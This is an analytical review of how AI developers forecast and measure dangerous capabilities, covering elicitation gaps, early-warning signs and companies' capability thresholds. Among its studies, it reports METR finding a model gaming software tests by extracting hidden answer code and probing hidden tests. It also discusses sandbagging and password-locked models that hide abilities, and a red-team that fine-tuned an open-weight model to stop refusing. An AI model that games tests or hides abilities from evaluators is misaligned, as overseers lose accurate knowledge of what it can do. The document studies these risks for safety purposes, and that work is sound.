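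AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The gap grows as models get stronger because stronger models could otherwise have finished those tasks. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

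AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which an attacker could easily afford. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold. In that example, each doubling adds about 5 points. Another 25 points would require 25 times the 50-million-token budget, or about $250 a run if the cost rose in proportion.

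Other fields benefit less from extra inference compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger compute budgets than testers normally allow. Average scores rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. They rose by only 0.3 points on the medical test HealthBench, although the budget was 625 times the usual one. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, was also 0.3 points, but the usual budget there was already large and the researchers did not quite double it.

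AISI's explanation is that extra computing time helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues found some support for this when they told models whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to try again added 25 points with that information and 9 without it. (Attackers often get such information for free, since an exploit either works or fails.)

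Not every security test shows the effect. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet hardly improved when the limit rose from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. This suggests that not every interrupted attempt would have succeeded with more tokens. It is weaker evidence against AISI's result, because the limit was doubled only once, compared with more than four doublings in AISI's test, and some models stop benefiting earlier than others.

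### When a model cheats on the test

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, and found that the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

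| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At the fastest of METR's earlier trends, one doubling every 89 days, that is more than 13 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

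METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work but assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. For estimating risk, the best way to count cheating may depend on which effect is being estimated. An attacker does not care how a model gets a result, and breaking the rules of a test is in some ways like breaking into a computer. A defender who receives a repair that passes the tests through a trick still has a vulnerable program. Counting cheating as success may therefore be more accurate for H, and counting it as failure more accurate for P. The comparison between cheating and hacking is loose, because a badly built test may be much easier to exploit than a real target, but it suggests that the same score should not be used for both effects.

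### Fine-tuning

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so its developer has to consider what others could turn it into. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

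Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on 264 security puzzles with a browser and a command line.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the retrained model no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A tester who looked only at the released model would have mistaken its refusals for inability. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

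The security scores hardly changed. Training on puzzles raised the score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version scored zero in simulated networks unless it received hints. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's solutions, added at most four points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches too early.

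Wallace and colleagues concluded that the retrained models were on average less capable than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" danger threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers agreed that even this training had not brought the model to High capability in biology or security.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports a clearer gain from fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which went from solving 2.0% of security puzzles at the first attempt to solving 7.7%. Fine-tuning probably added less to gpt-oss because that model had already had extensive training in using tools and completing long tasks. If so, the gap from fine-tuning depends on how thoroughly the developer trained the model before measuring it, and an estimate for one model can't be applied to another.

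It also matters whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or only brings out what it had already learned. *Bits That Count* finds that when the ability is already there, a single example can sometimes bring out much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, can recover up to half of the performance that fine-tuning adds. Snell and colleagues used a similar effect to forecast new abilities. Developers should treat an ability as already present if training a hundred parameters can bring it out.

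### Abilities that a model does not show

A model might also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. A developer could train a model to hide an ability from inspectors, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to hide their high emissions, or a model might learn to behave differently when it appears to be under test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, but that alone does not show that it held anything back.

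Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models with hidden abilities for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, because few natural examples are known. They trained the models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could tell exactly how much of that ability their methods had failed to recover.

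Fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the ability in programming and mathematics, while multiple-choice exams took a few hundred answers. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. This is encouraging for testers, since they need neither the password nor examples of every dangerous task.

But the quality of the examples mattered. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but often stayed well short of what it could do with the password, no matter how many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. If an ability is beyond both people and existing models, nobody has good examples to train on.

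Testers could instead reward the model when its own attempts succeeded. This often worked too, but only if the locked model sometimes gave a good answer without the password. When it imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics, it produced too few correct solutions to reward and learned much less.

Real hidden abilities could be harder to find than the ones researchers have hidden behind passwords. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into their models shortly before hiding it, which may have made it easier to recover. In a toy experiment with models that learned the password rule from the start, unlocking the behaviour took two to four times as many examples. Later researchers have made the locks stronger. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one that changes the model's internal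 activity as well as its answers when the password is absent.

### Can anyone put a limit on the gap?

Successful elicitation puts a lower bound on the gap g, but a developer needs an upper bound to rule out a reversal, and that is much harder to establish. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. For translating French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French dictionary in the prompt is not. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, and even if none would bring out an ability, the model might still gain it from fine-tuning or better tools.

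A failed search is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the search would probably have found the ability had it been there. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and a team then fails to find it. The chance falls to 4% if the team would find such an ability 90% of the time, to 18% if it would find it half the time, and to 26% if it would find it a fifth of the time. Repeating the search with the same methods adds little evidence, because methods that missed the ability once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

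Developers can use password-locked models to estimate how often a search for hidden abilities succeeds. One team hides an ability, another looks for it, and the developer counts the successes over many trials. The result applies only to abilities that people have hidden in this way, and the real success rate could be much lower.

The worst-case study of gpt-oss offers a different sort of limit, for one type of attacker with a stated budget and the methods of 2025. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training sets were small, their scaffolding was simple, and they had not restored the biology texts that OpenAI removed before training. They also estimated that an attacker would need about 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many tries might deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live network, but not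 one searching published code on their own computer.

A tester can give a model more computing time and see whether its score keeps rising. If it does, the test has not found the model's limit. A plateau may mean the model has run out of ability, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that the scaffolding or the way the test allocates its budget can also cause one. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score on ARC-AGI-3 reflected memory settings, and allowing more moves under the same settings might have done little to reveal that.

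*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's capability assessment is a lower limit, and that developers should publish it as one, along with the test conditions. It adds that a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it and respond when they find better methods. A company that publishes the weights cannot do this, so it has to try its hardest to elicit the model's capabilities before release and allow for methods that do not exist yet. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer" for the same reason, with protective measures starting below the level that currently looks dangerous.

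### When attackers and defenders elicit different amounts

So far g has moved only the score at which the reversal shows up, while the real level stayed where it was. That holds if everybody gets the same amount out of a model. If attackers gain g_A over the measured score m, and defenders gain g_D, the risk contribution is

R(m) = H(m + g_A) − P(m + g_D)

The difference between g_A and g_D then moves the reversal point itself. The table shows this effect using the invented figures for H and P from the first section.

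| Measured level | R if both sides get the measured level | R if attackers get one level more | R if defenders get one level more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −2 | −7 |
| 3 | −5 | −1 | −7 |
| 4 | −3 | +4 | −4 |
| 5 | +3 | +13 | +2 |
| 6 | +12 | +16 | +1 |
| 7 | +5 | +7 | −7 |

When attackers are one level ahead, the crossing point falls from 4.5 to 3.2. When defenders are one level ahead, it rises only to about 4.7, but the peak risk drops from 12 to 2. Even a developer who measured capability perfectly and knew both curves would misplace the crossing point by more than a level without knowing which side used the model better.

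Some evidence suggests that larger budgets help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, which tests attack, rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, which tests defense, runs that used more tokens did not necessarily score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score with about a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used. But this comparison is partly between different models, so it does not show that Opus 4.8 would have gained nothing from a larger budget. The evidence also covers only one test on each side, and one model barely improved on Cybench when its token limit doubled.

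Defenders can use computing time too. When AISI had several recent models attack a test copy of its own systems, every model found something worth fixing, and AISI expects that more tokens could turn up more. But maintainers already cannot keep up with the flaws that Anthropic reports, so searching the same code with another million tokens would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. An attacker who finds a working exploit with those tokens can use it the same day.

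## Do early-warning signs give more notice than extrapolation?

An early-warning indicator is a measurable sign that tends to appear before the ability of concern. A developer can watch for one instead of relying on a long extrapolation or a single test score. Such signs mostly give less notice than a trend does, but the best of them are more precise about the model in training than a trend through other models can be.

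### What a useful warning needs

Lead time, the interval between a warning and the event it warns of, has to be longer than the response takes. Three weeks is enough to stop a training run, but not enough for volunteer maintainers to repair thousands of software flaws.

A warning should also not sound when the event is not coming. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the event in which the warning sounds. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs will produce a dangerous ability, and the warning sounds in 9 of them.

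| False-alarm rate | False alarms in the other 90 runs | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 67% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 30% | 27 | 25% |

If only one run in 100 were dangerous, even the 5% warning would be right just 15% of the time. A developer who had paused for five false alarms might well ignore the sixth warning.

Measuring a warning sign's false-alarm rate requires many cases in which the event never comes. If the sign gives no alarm in any of n such cases, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This limit is 45% after 5 cases, 26% after 10 and 9% after 33. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 cases without an alarm.

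Leading developers can rarely compare a model that gained an ability with a similar one that did not. As Howe (2026) points out in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a company trains only one large model of a given kind.

### Easier tests that trigger fuller ones

The warnings that companies use come from tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", which are danger thresholds, and places an alert threshold below each one. The alert threshold is meant to be low enough that no model reaches the critical level before Google's next full assessment. Google calls the distance between the two levels a safety buffer.

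The buffer has to cover the time between tests as well as the time needed to respond. Let b be the buffer and s the interval between tests, both in months of progress. A model may pass the alert threshold just after a test, and the developer then finds out s months later. The developer therefore gets between b − s and b months of notice.

In 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. If it grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes about 9 months. An alert threshold set at one-sixth of the critical level would then give between zero and 9 months' notice, depending on when the next test falls. To guarantee six months, the threshold would have to be one-nineteenth of the critical level. The three-month rule could give more notice,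 but only of progress that shows up in the models Google is already fine-tuning.

Anthropic used a similar schedule in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which it has since replaced. The company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. A model met that standard if it represented a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky fields, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about 7 months, so the six-month condition would usually have come first. The fourfold condition mattered mainly when a new model was much stronger than the last.

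The six-month condition accounted for improvements in elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure those improvements directly. It also asked its testers for informal forecasts of how much scores would rise before the next full round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

On three of their four tests, Snell and colleagues' method could forecast an ability only when it was less than a fourfold increase in compute away. Anthropic's evaluations are a fourfold increase apart, so an ability could be too distant to forecast at one evaluation and fully present by the next.

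Alert thresholds rely on tasks that are easier than the attack they are meant to warn about. Suppose again that a task has several steps and a model gets each one right with the same probability. It completes half of all 5-step tasks when that probability is 87%, and half of all 20-step tasks when it is 96.6%. If the attack takes 20 steps, an alert based on the 5-step tasks would go off while the model was still making almost four times as many mistakes per step as it would at a 50% success rate on the attack.

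If the 20-step task takes a person four times as long, the buffer is two doublings of task length, which gives 16 months of notice at AISI's November 2025 rate and just over 9 months at its February 2026 rate. The alert shows that a model has reached the lower level, but predicting when a model will reach the higher one still requires extrapolation, so any error in the trend makes the estimate of notice wrong too. Google's policy allows for this, since the company may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress speeds up.

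A test that underestimates what a model can do can use up the whole buffer. When AISI allowed more tokens, the best models could complete tasks that were 2.8 doublings longer. A developer who tested at the lower limit, with a buffer of two doublings, would have received the alert only after attackers with the larger budget could do the harmful task. For this reason, Google tries to give models suitable scaffolding and computing time in its tests. For AI research, Google also looks at how much AI has sped up its own research, because it does not expect outsiders to try much harder than it does.

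*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) tested people instead of models. Fifty biology experts and fifty students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

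This design comes closer to measuring H than a benchmark does, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. But a small trial can easily miss a real effect, so finding no effect is weak evidence of safety. With about 25 people in each group, and individual scores that typically vary by 2 points (an assumed figure), the true gain would have to be about 1.6 points for the trial to detect it four times out of five.

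### Alerts that stayed on, and one that went off

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro each reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and that Google then confirmed that none had reached the critical level. The same happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to a passage from its model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site on AI governance.

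It would be unfair to call these false alarms, since a later model may still reach the critical level. An alert that stays on for four models has given plenty of notice, but it no longer helps anyone judge how close the danger is. The underlying scores did not help much either. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set and none of the 13 in the newer one from start to finish. The older set had almost no room left to show improvement, and the newer one had not begun to show any. (Failing all 13 is also consistent with a true success rate of up to 21%.)

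By October 2026, Google was less sure that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was below the capability thresholds. Zvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds".

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off Google's alert for chemical and biological weapons. At first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not. The later Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert, even though it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another, which covers laboratory problems in virology. Between the two releases, Google had revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm instead of capability alone.

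There is a good case for that change, because expected harm is closer to what matters. But it makes the two results not comparable, so nobody can use them to calculate how reliable the alert is. The same problem arises whenever a developer moves an alert threshold after a model has passed it. Google's policy permits this if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. To learn whether its warnings work, a developer would have to keep scoring new models against the old threshold as well.

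### Statistical signs of an approaching shift

All of these tests cover only abilities that somebody has thought of. Ecologists have looked for signs of sudden change that might work even when the mechanism is unknown. A lake, for example, can stay clear for years while nutrients build up, then suddenly turn murky. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) reviews evidence that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a shift, an effect called critical slowing down.

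A simple equation shows why slower recovery leaves a statistical trace. Let x be the system's distance from its resting state, and let a be the share of a disturbance that remains one step later:

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + noise

Far from the tipping point, *a* is small and disturbances die out quickly. As the system approaches it, *a* rises towards 1. The correlation between one observation and the next equals *a*, and the variance of *x* is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − *a*².

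| Share of disturbance left after one step, a | Steps until half of it is gone | Variance, relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer who knows nothing about lakes could therefore watch for rising correlation and variance. Much of the support for these signs comes from looking back at systems known to have collapsed, and Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* that selecting systems this way can bias the evidence. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but that chance could occasionally push into collapse. The supposed warning signs appeared more often in the simulations that collapsed than in the simulations as a whole.

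This happens because several shocks in the same direction can cause a collapse and also look like slow recovery. The fallacy is to confuse the chance of seeing the sign before a collapse with the chance of a collapse after seeing the sign. Researchers who study only collapses can estimate the first but not the second, because they don't know how often the sign appears without a collapse following.

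It is doubtful that critical slowing down applies to AI training, because training is meant to keep changing the model, which leaves it no resting state to return to. Data on successive models are also scarce. With 50 observations, an estimate of *a* is uncertain by about 0.08, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 is barely detectable. If a leading model came out every two months, collecting 50 observations would take about eight years. Checkpoints within a training run are far more plentiful, and researchers have tried general-purpose signs on them.

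Howe tested one early-warning sign on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early and only much later learns to handle new ones. The sign was a statistic of the network's internal activity, computed without knowing the right answers. It seemed to give 34,200 training steps of notice. But when Howe ran a confirmation test with rules fixed in advance, the sign appeared in new runs that never learned to generalise. The result would have looked excellent if he had left those runs out. The sign had mostly been detecting the changes he had made to some of the runs to speed up or delay grokking.

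### Precursors inside the network

If general signs are unreliable, a developer can look for the parts of a specific ability as they form. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes "progress measures", quantities inside a network that change smoothly as a mechanism forms, even before behaviour changes.

The clearest example comes from a small network that learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It soon memorised its training examples, but stayed near chance on new ones for a long time before improving sharply. Researchers worked out how the finished network added numbers, then looked for that method in copies saved earlier in training. The method had developed gradually during the long period before the network's accuracy on new examples improved. Language models behave similarly. In one study, attention patterns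 that follow sentence structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved. In another, the parts that recall facts formed while the model's factual knowledge seemed to have stalled.

Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers start from a mechanism they know exists and trace it backwards, a method Boettiger and Hastings criticised in ecology. Howe's preprint is one of the few attempts to avoid this problem. It has a single author and covers only small models, but it reports lead times, false alarms and forecasts fixed in advance.

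Induction is the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, a model with this ability predicts "Lovelace". This requires at least two attention heads, small units that look up earlier words, to work together. One, called a previous-token head, records which word came before each word. The other uses these records to find what followed "Ada" last time. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that the previous-token heads form first, and that models with more than one layer then gain the ability abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

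Howe trained 30 two-layer models, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language that often repeated itself. He counted induction as present once repetition improved a model's predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive checks. The early-warning sign was the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reaching a fixed score.

The alarms sounded in almost exactly the same order as the models gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it detected the jump as it happened. Its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run its alarm sounded after the ability had appeared. Howe therefore argues that anyone claiming early warning should report both the correlation and the lead.

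He also trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on the same language without any repetition, so they had nothing to learn it from, and five had only one layer, which is too few. The alarm did not go off in any of them. He then tested the rule, unchanged, on new setups.

| Setup | Forecast range contained the true step | Median lead | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
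| Original models | 15 of 15 runs held back for testing | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 | Not stated | None |

The original rule failed when training moved at a different pace, so it had to be revised. It forecast that the ability would appear within a 300-step range centred 975 steps after the alarm. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability, so the ability would have fallen outside this range. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm tended to come 84% of the way to the ability, however many steps that took. The revised rule therefore multiplies the alarm step by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the ends of the range.

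This makes the forecast more robust but much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a range from about 6,100 to 7,500, roughly 1,400 steps wide. In the original 30 runs, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so someone who had seen those runs could have predicted a range only slightly wider for the next run before it started. The alarm was much more informative than past runs only under the original rule, which worked as long as the pace of training stayed the same. In this experiment, past runs gave the most notice, and the alarm could narrow the range once training was well under way.

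### A language built to cause false alarms

A previous-token head might also form for reasons unrelated to induction. Howe built a second artificial language in which the previous word helps predict the next one even without repetition. He then trained ten models on a version of this language from which they could not learn induction, and the simple alarm went off in all ten.

To fix this, he required two signs at the same check, the previous-token head and a slight improvement in how the model handled repeated text. The combined alarm did not go off in any of the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that gained the ability, it ranked them perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The behavioural sign also briefly gave false alarms in two of ten runs, so neither sign was reliable alone.

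Ten silent runs are still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%, and all 33 blocked runs in the language-model experiments together are consistent with a rate as high as 9%. More importantly, the simple alarm had a perfect record until somebody designed a case to defeat it. If Howe had stopped after his first language, a developer could have adopted an alarm that sounded every time for the wrong reason.

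A warning sign can also fail when the training method changes. In his grokking experiments, which covered 466 runs, a forecaster that combined several signs gave a median lead of 10,400 steps with few false alarms, but its lead collapsed when he changed how the models were trained. It had avoided false alarms by relying on the details of training that he changed. A simpler sign still gave notice after the change but was more prone to false alarms. Companies often change their training methods, so they would need to recheck such a warning with new blocked runs after each significant change.

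Howe examined seven sets of saved copies from three public families of models that other people had trained. In all seven, the previous-token head appeared before the ability. In the smallest Pythia models, the head was clearly present after about 1 billion tokens, when repetition still made almost no difference to the predictions. By the next saved copy, the models had the full ability. But all five Pythia sets gained it after the same amount of text, probably because they shared training settings, so they can't be used to test whether the head predicts differences between runs in when the ability appears.

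The smallest Pythia model later lost part of the ability. A warning system that stops monitoring an ability once it appears would miss such a change, which could matter if the ability contributes to P.

### Why this does not yet work for dangerous abilities

Induction is about the easiest case for early warning, because researchers had already worked out the mechanism and Howe knew where to look. Nobody has published a comparable account of how a model writes a working exploit, and the skill probably draws on many mechanisms that also serve harmless programming. An alarm tied to any one of those mechanisms could go off because the model was learning ordinary programming, just as the previous-token head formed in the second language because it was useful for something else.

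Blocked runs would also be expensive. Howe trained all his models on a single consumer graphics card, but to get a usable false-alarm rate, a company would have to train dozens of large models that lack one ability. It could do this by removing the relevant text from the training data, for example. Howe suggests a shared library of such runs as the most practical next step. Barez and colleagues describe 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on text without biohazard information, so part of the method has already been used at a moderate scale.

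Even if the 84% figure held for large models, which is unknown, the notice would be short. If an ability appeared on day 60 of a training run, the warning would come on about day 51. Nine days is enough to pause the run and test a checkpoint, but Snell and colleagues' method can give months of notice. Developers also can't use an internal precursor to anticipate abilities that appear only after pretraining, unless they monitor fine-tuning in the same way.

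Barez and colleagues cite a method that predicts during fine-tuning whether a model will start to exploit flaws in its reward system instead of doing the task well. It uses measures such as how much the model's behaviour has drifted and how varied its answers are. Given one case in which this later happens and one in which it doesn't, the method gives the first a higher score about 82% of the time. That is much better than chance, but it isn't a false-alarm rate, which depends on the score at which the developer sets the alarm. Their survey found no published system that monitors training, responds to a warning and checks the result at scale.

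### How the approaches compare

| | Extrapolation | Alert thresholds and test triggers | General statistical signs | Internal precursors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before training, often by months, with wide ranges | Before release of the tested model, and sometimes before training of the next; after release if the developer tests again | During training at best | During training, in about the last sixth of the time before the ability appears |
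| False alarms | Researchers usually report forecast errors instead | No measured rate; Google's cyber alert stayed on for at least four models | High when tested against runs without the event | None in 33 blocked runs for the combined signal, in small models |
| Dependence on elicitation | High, because the trend runs through test scores | High, because poor elicitation delays the alert | Low for signs inside the network | Low during training, but blind to later tools and scaffolding |
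| Ability to catch an unnamed capability | A general index shows progress but not which ability is coming | Poor; a compute trigger can prompt tests, but only for dangers someone has named | Possible in principle, unproven in practice | None without a known mechanism |

Extrapolation usually gives the longest notice, and a developer who has only a plan and a budget has little else to go on. Extrapolation is weakest when chance makes the same ability appear early in one training run and late in another, and this is where internal precursors could help most. Alert thresholds are the only indicator here that companies already use for dangerous abilities, but how much notice the thresholds give depends on the same trends as extrapolation.

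All four signs track capability rather than the protective effect, P. A perfect alarm for exploit-writing would show that H was about to rise, but R might still fall if defenders were gaining faster. Companies are aware of this. Anthropic justified its threshold for biological weapons partly by saying it saw no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defence. It set no formal threshold for cyberattacks in the same policy, and noted that defensive uses might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tells companies to weigh the benefits to defenders when they set cyber thresholds. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum offers an indicator that would show when those benefits were running out.

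Such an indicator would probably have to come from outside the model, where critical slowing down may be a better fit than it is in training. A software project that can repair 10 flaws a week and normally receives 5 reports a week would clear a burst of 20 extra reports in 4 weeks. If it normally received 9 a week, the same burst would take 20 weeks to clear, and at 10 or more the backlog would never clear. The slower recovery would be visible before the share of flaws that the project repairs began to fall.

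## How have attempts to name danger levels in advance turned out?

AI companies have named dangerous capability levels in advance since 2023, long enough to compare those levels with what happened. Their thresholds locate only the harmful effect, H, and no company seems to have named a level for the difference between H and the protective effect, P. Finding the reversal level requires locating H first, and companies have found even that difficult.

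### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The policy described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

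Anthropic had also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to argue for action by other companies and governments, according to its post introducing version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). This could work only if people outside the company agreed that the model had crossed the threshold.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, without having established that any model needed them. According to the *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give the kind of help with weapons that ASL-3 guards against, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

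One of the tests behind that decision used a preset danger threshold that may have been impossible to reach. People planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and those with help scored 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had set a fivefold gain as the threshold for significant risk. But the unaided group scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would have required a score of 125%. Unless scores could exceed 100%, the largest possible gain was fourfold.

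Nine months later, Anthropic still could not say whether its models had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it called preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models could pass most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

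Suppose a developer initially sees a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and every dangerous model would pass the quick tests. A pass raises that chance to about 90% if only 5% of harmless models pass, but to only 32% if 90% of them pass because they were all trained on a great deal of biology. A fail would still show that a model is not dangerous, but models no longer fail these tests.

The zone was wide. Epoch measured its capability index rising by 14 or 15 points a year. At that rate, the index would have risen by about 11 points in those nine months, nearly half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

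The latest version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on its models.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Finding in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached it |
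| CB-2, new weapons | Stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop and use a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Not reached |

"Otherwise" refers to a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic therefore measures this part of H from a fixed baseline, which at least doesn't rise with each new model.

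The finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reached it with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

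Much of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from few people. For example, only three experts gave feedback on how much it could help with chemical weapons. An automated test of designing RNA sequences may also have understated the model's ability, because it allowed only one million tokens, a fiftieth of AISI's higher limit for security tasks.

### The wet-lab trial

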